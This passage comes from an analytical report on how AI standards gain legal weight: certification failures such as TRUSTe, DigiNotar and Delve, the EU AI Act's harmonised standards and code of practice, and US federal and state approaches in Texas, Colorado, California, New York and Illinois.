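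### Why popularity means less for a safety standard

An interoperability standard like MCP is meant to let different products work together. If it fails, developers find out the first time they try to connect something. Each new user also makes it more useful to the others, so wide use is part of what makes it good. A buyer can rely on MCP's popularity when deciding whether to build on it, but not as evidence that it is secure, because an agent can connect to a malicious server as easily as to a legitimate one.

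Safety standards don't get tested in this way, because the company that chooses the standard often isn't the one that suffers if it is too weak. When a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, it harms patients, perhaps months later, and they may never connect the harm with the standard the vendor followed. A lax standard is also cheaper to meet. If buyers can't distinguish it from a strict one, vendors have good reason to prefer it, and it may spread because it is lax.

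Something like this happened with privacy seals for websites. In a study published in 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman used an independent service's safety ratings to compare sites that had a seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and the requirements were loose enough for them to qualify.

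A safety standard's popularity is better evidence of its quality if the people who choose it also pay for its failures. An insurer is in this position when it picks the standard that its customers must meet.

### Certificates that proved worthless

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

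Even a genuine audit can miss serious weaknesses. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued the digital credentials that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, and an outside auditor had certified it against an ETSI standard. In 2011 a hacker broke in and created hundreds of false credentials, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Investigators found weak passwords and out-of-date software. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's credentials, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

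A more recent case concerns Delve, an American start-up that sold automated help with ISO/IEC 27001 and with SOC 2, an American type of audit report on security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The auditors, which Delve had presented as American, were allegedly Indian "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. After these allegations, Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

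ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifiers, already addresses this kind of arrangement. It forbids certifiers to market their work as linked to a consultancy's and requires them to correct any consultancy that promises faster or easier certification if the client uses that certifier. SOC 2 reports come from accountants and fall outside those rules. For ISO/IEC 27001, the rules help only if an accreditation body enforces them, and it can't do that for a certifier that never sought accreditation. Gupta suggests government-run accreditation for firms that audit AI, which would let a public authority exclude bad auditors, provided the law also required auditors to be accredited.

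For now, customers bear much of the risk. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face legal liability. The alleged methods left signs that a buyer could also look for in an AI certificate: an audit that took days when others take months, an auditor with no real office at its stated address, and a report whose text is almost identical to another company's.

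## How the European Union decides which standards count

A standard has special legal effect under the EU's AI Act only after the European Commission has cited it in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the standards it requested for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

### From request to citation

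Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, sets out the procedure, and Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act add to it. The Commission first drafts a request that names the legal requirements the standards must cover and sets a deadline. It consults the standards bodies and the recognised organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. A committee of national governments then votes on the text. The standards body that receives the request has one month to accept or refuse it, and because it is a private organisation, the Commission can't force it to do the work.

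The current request for AI standards is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the first request from 2023. It covers ten areas. Each standard must separate the clauses that a company needs for legal compliance from the rest. An annex, known as Annex Z, must match the clauses to the AI Act's requirements and list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. Referring to another standard is not enough to cover a requirement. If a standard's definitions differ from the Act's, the Act's definitions prevail.

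When the standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the request and the law. Outside consultants usually carry out this evaluation, according to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (*Journal of Standardisation*). If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision listing the standard's number and title, but not its text, in the Official Journal. It can also list a standard with a restriction, for example to exclude a clause that is too weak.

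A national government or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard before or after the Commission cites it. The Commission must then decide whether to cite the standard, restrict the citation or withdraw the citation. Companies and campaign groups have no such right, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. Withdrawing the citation ends the presumption of conformity, but CEN and CENELEC can still sell the standard. Anyone relying on a harmonised standard should therefore check periodically that the citation still stands.

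### What the presumption of conformity protects

The European Commission explains that the presumption puts the burden on public authorities to show that a product doesn't comply. Suppose a company sells software that scores loan applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use, and follows a future harmonised standard on training data. A regulator that doubts the quality of the data would have to show what is wrong with them. Without the standard, the company would have to justify its own method.

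The regulator could still win by showing that the company followed the standard only on paper, or that the system breaks the law despite meeting it. The presumption doesn't change how other laws apply, and it applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on data wouldn't help the company in a dispute about human oversight.

Harmonised standards can also save a company the cost of an outside assessor. The AI Act lets makers of most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, assess their own products whether or not they follow a standard. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications in full. If the Commission has restricted the citation of a standard, an outside body has to assess the restricted part.

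A similar rule applies to AI in some products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. Some of those laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, these manufacturers can avoid the assessment only if they also apply harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. EN 18286 covers quality management, so it isn't enough. Unless the other standards arrive in time, these manufacturers will have to pay for an assessment they might otherwise have avoided.

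### EN 18286 from approval to citation

National members approved EN 18286 in a vote that closed in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its formal adoption to 12 July. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and announced the citation on 19 October. Some sources therefore date the standard to July and others to October.

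For three months, then, EN 18286 was a finished European standard without a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) correctly said that the citation was still to come. But in July BSI, which sells the British edition, was already advertising it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That claim was premature, and it was also too broad, because no quality management standard could give a presumption of conformity with the whole Act. iTeh Standards' sales page *prEN 18286* (2026) is more careful, saying that the presumption applies when the Official Journal cites a standard. It also lists the Commission's two requests, M/593 and M/613. A buyer who finds either number on a standard's record knows that the Commission asked for the standard, but still has to look for the citation.

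The Commission asked for EN 18286 to cover everything in Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes monitoring systems after sale. It also told the drafters to cover the Act's rules on technical documentation, mainly in this standard. Annex Z lists the clauses that correspond to each legal requirement, and any restriction on the citation would appear in the implementing decision. A company should check both. It should also check the year of its edition, because the Commission would have to cite a revised edition separately.

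The wording of the AI Act leaves some doubt about whether the citation creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which are about the AI system itself, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission's request also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Regulation 2026/1744 didn't change Article 40(1), but it added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. The legislators therefore seem to think the presumption can extend to Article 17. A regulator would also find it awkward to give no weight to a standard that the Commission had requested, checked and cited for this purpose. Still, a cautious company would keep evidence of how it meets Article 17, rather than just a certificate.

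The citation has little immediate effect because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. For now, it shows companies that the Commission considers this text a sound basis for preparing for them.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

EU standardisation policy generally prefers international standards, and thousands of pages of international AI standards already existed when the European Commission made its requests. But the request says that harmonised standards for the AI Act should be based on ISO or IEC texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires.

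The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, for example, define "risk" differently. In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which could include a late product launch or an unexpectedly large profit. A company applying the ISO standard must consider how its AI affects people, but it starts from its own objectives. Article 17 of the Act instead sets out 13 legally required elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, testing before, during and after development, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

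The Commission's position is reasonable. If ISO/IEC 42001 gave a presumption of conformity, a company could limit its management system to activities of its own choosing and still claim the presumption for a high-risk product outside that scope. World Trade Organization rules also allow governments to depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

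Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of their work on responsibilities, records and internal audits for EN 18286, but the certificate gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The standards still missing and the new deadlines

The table lists the ten requested areas, the part of the AI Act that each supports and the main European document for each area. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

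| Area | AI Act | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | Article 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
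| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286, cited October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 |

In October 2026 European Parliament Research reported that all the standards except EN 18286 were still under development. CEN and CENELEC had missed both of the Commission's deadlines, April 2025 and 31 August 2025. The second was never realistic, because the Commission adopted the revised request on 23 June, only ten weeks earlier. CEN and CENELEC introduced temporary shortcuts in October 2025 but still hadn't produced a full set of standards by the following autumn. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it.

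Regulation 2026/1744 delays the Act's high-risk rules. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to meet the rules unless their design changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of products that may escape them.

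In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as a final limit. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. This is better for the rule of law, because a private committee's progress no longer affects when a law begins to apply. But companies could have to comply in December 2027 without a standard for some of their duties. The law doesn't require them to use a standard, but without one they would have to write their own account of how they meet each requirement.

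The amended Act also requires the Commission to request more standards, to help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product safety laws together. These could spare a maker of medical devices from preparing two sets of tests and paperwork. But under the amended Act, they should build on the AI standards cited in the Official Journal, and so far there is only one.

### Common specifications as the fallback

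If standards bodies don't deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. These give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards missed their deadline.
- They don't deal adequately with fundamental rights.
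- They don't comply with the request.

There must also be no harmonised standard for the requirements cited in the Official Journal, and no such citation expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, small firms, civil society and academics. National governments vote on the specifications before the Commission adopts them.

CEN and CENELEC's missed deadlines already satisfy one of the four grounds. Whether a citation is expected "within a reasonable period" is open to argument, since the drafts are still moving forward. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February that it had no plans for common specifications for now. But Regulation 2026/1744 puts some pressure on the Commission by stating that it should have support for the high-risk rules in place in good time, and by mentioning common specifications as one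 form of support.

Common specifications would have some advantages over standards, because everyone could read them for free and voters would know which institution to blame for a bad one. But the Commission would need enough technical staff to write and update them, and the standards bodies already have trouble finding experts. Common specifications would also be harder to ignore than standards, because a company that doesn't follow one has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent, even though they are nominally optional.

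The fallback specification is supposed to be temporary. When the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the specification or the overlapping part of it. This protects the standards bodies' role, but a company that relied on the specification to comply might have to start again.

### Why the Commission chose CEN and CENELEC over ETSI

EU law recognises three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but the Commission sent its request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC. Those two must take account of ETSI's work where appropriate, particularly on cybersecurity, specifications for individual sectors, and testing. Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 ETSI standards on AI, finished or in progress, in November 2025, against 40 from JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. But 31 of JTC 21's projects were meant to become harmonised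 standards, and as far as Hennessy and Mügge could tell, none of ETSI's were.

The request doesn't explain the choice. One likely reason is that JTC 21 had existed since 2021 and that CEN and CENELEC have long written standards for EU product safety laws. Another is ETSI's voting system. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing all interested parties. It warned that it might revise Regulation 1025/2012 if the standards bodies didn't improve their governance.

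Regulation 2022/2480, which the EU adopted that December, leaves the decisions on requested standards to national standards bodies, from accepting the request to withdrawing the standard. This gave the Commission less reason to avoid ETSI. The Commission has since included ETSI in its request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, so it appears to choose the body case by case.

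An "EN" prefix doesn't make a standard harmonised. For example, ETSI's EN 304 223, on AI security, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because it wasn't written in response to the Commission's request and the Official Journal hasn't cited it for that purpose. Hennessy and Mügge note that only about a fifth of CEN and CENELEC's 19,000 standards are harmonised.

ETSI may still influence compliance with the AI Act indirectly. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Following a harmonised ETSI standard under the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a company comply with both laws.

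### How much control the Commission keeps

Hennessy and Mügge ask how the EU can delegate the detail of the AI Act to private organisations without losing control of it. They divide the Commission's methods into hard control, which relies on legal powers, and soft control, which relies on persuasion, money and expertise. They examined more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025.

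The hard controls are strongest over CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The EU gave them the exclusive right to write harmonised standards and could take it away. It also decides which standards to request, can refuse to cite a standard, and can change the voting rules, as it did in 2022. But taking away their role would be difficult in practice, because all three are independent organisations with their own income and the EU has no obvious replacement. Once a standards body accepts a request, the Commission also has no formal say over the content until the text comes back for assessment.

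The Commission has less power over ISO and IEC, whose authority doesn't come from the EU. It can recognise their work or decline to use it, but it can't make them more inclusive. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards as liaison organisations, although EU law entitles all three to take part in the European bodies. This is another reason for the Commission to be wary of adopting an international text unchanged.

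Soft control happens mostly in meetings. The European Commission says its observers in JTC 21 help identify problems early but don't draft text. Two drafters told Hennessy and Mügge that officials in both SC 42 and JTC 21 commented on texts that conflicted with the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this evidence cautiously because the interviews were off the record and the meetings were confidential. A Commission official told them that people win arguments in standards committees through knowledge rather than political pressure.

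The Commission may also influence standards bodies through funding. It funds specific AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC, and a separate EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts in various technologies. Hennessy and Mügge also found that ETSI's funding from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut. It coincided with the dispute over ETSI's voting rules, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Commission was punishing ETSI.

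Hennessy and Mügge warn that too much intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. That is a real risk if officials settle technical disputes in private. But the Commission has to answer for the standards it cites, so waiting until the end to point out that a draft conflicts with the law would be odd. The larger problem is that outsiders can't see what officials asked for. The European Ombudsman's call in November for more transparency applies to the Commission's influence as much as to the companies'.

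### How the courts made harmonised standards part of the law

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards in a dispute about crushed rock. James Elliott Construction had used rock from Irish Asphalt beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such rock even though a private organisation had written it.

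In October 2016 the Court held that it could. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference, and because it had legal effects under an EU directive. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was fit for purpose under a sales contract. By the same reasoning, an AI supplier might follow a harmonised standard and still owe a customer compensation for a product that doesn't do what the contract promised.

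*James Elliott* gave the Commission a reason to examine standards more closely, because citing one now meant adding to EU law. The Commission has since begun citing standards through formal decisions and has strengthened its checks. Industry groups have complained that these checks delay citations. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption, which is short compared with the time CEN and CENELEC took to write it.

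If harmonised standards are law, charging people to read them is hard to defend. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four standards on toys and on the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because citizens must be able to know the rules that apply to them and check whether a product meets them.

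Under the Court's ruling, people can ask the European Commission for access to standards. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to publish them for free, and shops can still charge for copies. In its request for AI standards, the Commission acknowledges that the resulting standards may be subject to such access requests. Now that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286, anyone who wants to read it without paying has a strong case for asking the Commission. The ruling is less helpful to people who want earlier drafts or meeting minutes.

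ISO and IEC responded by suing the Commission in the General Court in late 2024 (case T-631/24). Many European standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, and they object to the Commission giving people access to material that they own and sell. Their financial concern is understandable, since sales of standards help pay for writing them, but their argument is weaker if a European company needs the text to understand its legal position. Among the AI standards, the dispute matters most for ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, because ISO and IEC lead that project. It is harder for them to object to the release of EN 18286, which is a European text. The Court's online register shows the current status of the case.

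### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has not asked any standards body to write standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, although Article 40 of the AI Act allows harmonised standards for them. Instead it relies on a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Independent experts chosen by the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, led the drafting of the code. The process took about ten months, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, including model developers, academics and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts before the final version, so outsiders could follow the changes more easily than they can at JTC 21. But no national standards bodies voted on the text, and the experts didn't need the participants' consensus.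 On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, declared the code adequate.

Companies choose whether to sign the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI did, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The code therefore has legal weight, although it isn't a standard under EU law.

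The code of practice has less weight than a harmonised standard, however, because it doesn't shift the burden of proof. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act, which could have given it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate and monitors how well it works.

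For a fast-moving subject like testing a model for dangerous capabilities, a code that experts can revise in months is probably more useful than a standard that takes three years. But the arrangement gives the Commission a lot of power. It chose the people who wrote the code, judged their work, and now enforces the law the code interprets. With a harmonised standard, private organisations and their national members choose who writes the text, which gives others a chance to block one that suits only the Commission. Unlike JTC 21, however, the Commission answers to the European Parliament. Industry also influences the code, since the companies it covers helped to draft it and can decline to sign if they dislike the result.

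Someone buying a general-purpose model should treat a signature as the developer's public commitment to follow a known set of rules. The developer doesn't receive a certificate for signing, but the Commission can check whether it follows those rules.

### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

In 2022 the Commission threatened to revise Regulation 1025/2012, and in October 2026 it proposed replacing the regulation altogether. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the text and may change it considerably.

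Until they do, the existing rules on requests, objections and citations continue to apply, including the 2022 rule on national votes. Companies preparing for December 2027 should plan around these rules but follow the negotiations. The amendments to the AI Act took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, so a new standardisation law could pass before the high-risk rules apply.

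## How United States law decides which standards count

In the United States, each federal agency decides which standards to rely on, and the states that regulate AI have made their own arrangements. The country has no equivalent to the EU's citation of standards in the *Official Journal*, so a standard that helps a company under one American law may not help it under another.

### The federal preference for consensus standards

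The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where they can, instead of writing their own. An agency may refuse if a standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must then explain its decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. The Act applies to agencies, so a company gains nothing from it until an agency adopts a particular standard.

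In Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, OMB tells agencies how to apply the Act. OMB says the circular's policies aim to minimise agencies' reliance on "government-unique standards". The circular defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five features of its procedure: openness, balance between interests, due process, a right of appeal and consensus. It does not list approved organisations.

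IEEE can meet this definition, although EU law doesn't recognise the organisation. Many consortia don't meet it, for example because only paying members can vote or appeal, but they could by changing their rules. OMB accepts that agencies may use consortium standards anyway, particularly in information technology. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, one of the best-known American documents on AI, isn't the kind that federal policy prefers either, because a government agency wrote it.

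The same five features help protect a standards body from antitrust claims. Under a 2004 law, a court can't treat a qualifying body's standards work as automatically illegal and must weigh its effect on competition. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute over who qualifies. NSS Labs, which tested security software, had sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), and AMTSO cited the 2004 law in asking the court to dismiss the most serious claims. In June 2019 the US Justice Department intervened, arguing that the court first had to establish whether AMTSO's procedures had the required features. Competitors can't get this protection just by calling their group a standards organisation, which matters for the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

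### How the FDA recognises standards for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the clearest American procedure for deciding whether a standard counts. Since 1997, federal law has let the agency recognise all or part of a standard from a national or international standards organisation. Device makers can then use the standard to meet some of the requirements for selling a product.

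Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. The agency has 60 days to decide and must give its reasons. If it agrees, it adds the standard to a public database and announces the decision in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The database entry shows which edition the FDA has recognised and, if recognition is partial, which clauses it left out and why. For example, the FDA recognises only part of ISO 10993-1, on the biological safety of materials in medical devices, because some of the text conflicts with its own guidance.

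A company that makes software to look for tumours in X-rays can declare in its application that it meets a standard the FDA recognises. The FDA will then usually ask for less supporting paperwork on the matters the standard covers. The agency can still request the test data, and a false declaration is illegal. The company can also use a different method, but it has to justify that method.

One AI-related entry is CR34971, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. It gives guidance on applying ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to machine learning, but sets no limits on errors. A company that follows it will look for problems such as training data that leave out some kinds of patients.

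FDA recognition of a standard resembles citation in the *Official Journal*, but the FDA doesn't have to commission the standard first, and it has long accepted ISO and IEC texts. The agency also reviews many of the products itself, so it can see how well the standards it recognises work in practice. No American agency does this for AI in general.

### The defence in Texas for companies that follow a framework

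NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides managing AI risk into four functions. An organisation *governs* by setting policies and responsibilities, *maps* what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by deciding what to do about each one. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which covers 12 risks of systems that produce text or images and lists just over 200 suggested actions. Neither document has a pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone.

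Texas made NIST's Profile part of a legal defence. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A defendant can avoid liability if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile and discovers its violation through an internal review. The Act also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" instead of the Profile.

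Following the Profile doesn't seem to excuse a violation that the company never found, because the words "discovers a violation" come before all the options in the statute. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing or through a complaint doesn't need to follow a framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the defence more broadly, and presents substantial compliance as a separate safe harbour from the one for companies that find a violation by testing. The sentence in the statute is badly drafted, and a court could read it more generously.

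Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the case goes ahead, the court decides whether the company substantially complied, which will be hard to judge when a document mostly suggests actions. The court may also have to decide what "recognized" means, because the Act doesn't define it. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, since national standards bodies approved it. It is much less clear whether AIUC-1, which a start-up launched in 2025, would qualify.

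A Texas cybersecurity law avoids some of this uncertainty. It lists several acceptable documents, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 series, so a company can check whether its choice is included. The AI law is more flexible, but a company may not know whether its framework counts until somebody sues.

The words "most recent version" also give NIST some influence over Texas law. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. If NIST made a similar change to the Profile, a Texas company's defence would depend on the new text, even though Texas legislators had not voted on it.

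### Colorado's repealed list

Colorado's 2024 AI Act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and accepted other recognised frameworks if they were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's own requirements. This test was clearer than the Texas wording because a court could compare an unfamiliar framework with those requirements. The attorney general could also designate further frameworks.

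The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original start date, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the category of "high-risk" AI. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

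Many compliance guides still describe the 2024 provision, so a vendor may claim that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate protects it in Colorado, even though that law has been repealed. The details of the new law are unsettled. On 6 October the state's Department of Law published draft rules and said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define such violations. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. It represents the businesses that would have to comply, but it is right that a company can't plan around an official's discretion.

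### California's duty to describe

California took a different approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill text at CalMatters.

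The developer chooses which standards to discuss, and the law doesn't require it to adopt any. A company could arguably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the duty as documenting "alignment" with standards, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

Still, SB 53 makes a developer's claims about standards more reliable than they used to be. A large developer must comply with its own published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a court would decide whether the company had followed its framework. If the framework says the developer applies a named standard to every new model, the developer must do so. But the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework's wording vague.

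Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its voluntary safety policy as a separate document. It had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, so it could cite at least one international standard, although that standard does not involve testing models.

"Industry-consensus best practices" are easier for developers to satisfy. Several large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so when one of them cites the Forum's reports, it is citing practices it helped write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes frontier AI policy more generally as a coevolution between governments and companies. A reader should check whether the developer names particular documents and editions in its framework, says which parts it applies, and explains what it has left out.

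The lack of minimum content was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this approach. The advocacy group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures.

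Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 by arguing that experts don't yet agree on standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so legislators first need the information the disclosures will produce. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence. This is a good argument against writing a detailed test into a statute in 2025, but a weaker one against letting an agency set minimum standards later. If no agency could do so, the legislature would have to pass a new law each time the evidence supported a new minimum.

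In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published advice on applying SB 53 and similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in the frameworks among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

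This advice addresses the main weakness of SB 53, since disclosure is of limited use if nobody can check it. But verification can show only that a company follows the practices it describes, and those may be undemanding. The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

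New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had originally included a provision for independent audits, which was dropped during negotiations that industry strongly influenced.

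The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, kept its audit requirement. It uses the same wording as California's law to require large developers to describe their approach to standards. From January 2028, these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

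The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify whose. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accountancy profession's rules for auditing financial statements. Their guidance on staying independent and gathering enough evidence is useful for any audit, but they don't cover how to tell whether a company has properly tested a model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

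Somebody will have to fill this gap before 2028. Accountants could adapt their existing rules, AI auditors could agree on a method, or developers could promote one through their own organization. Whoever does it first will have considerable influence, because a practice soon looks "generally accepted" once most auditors use it. In a dispute, a judge will probably ask what other auditors do.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Act as a move from describing safety processes to showing that they work. This is partly true, because the auditor must assess a developer's internal controls and report any material deviation from the law. But the NYU Stern Center points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Two developers could therefore both receive a clean audit even if one promises to delay any model that helps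 novices make a pathogen and the other promises only to discuss such a model at a board meeting.

All three states let developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. "Standard" here means government requirements (the Illinois Act refers to federal laws, regulations or guidance documents), so an ISO certificate wouldn't qualify. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also accepts a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

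### Private verifiers in California

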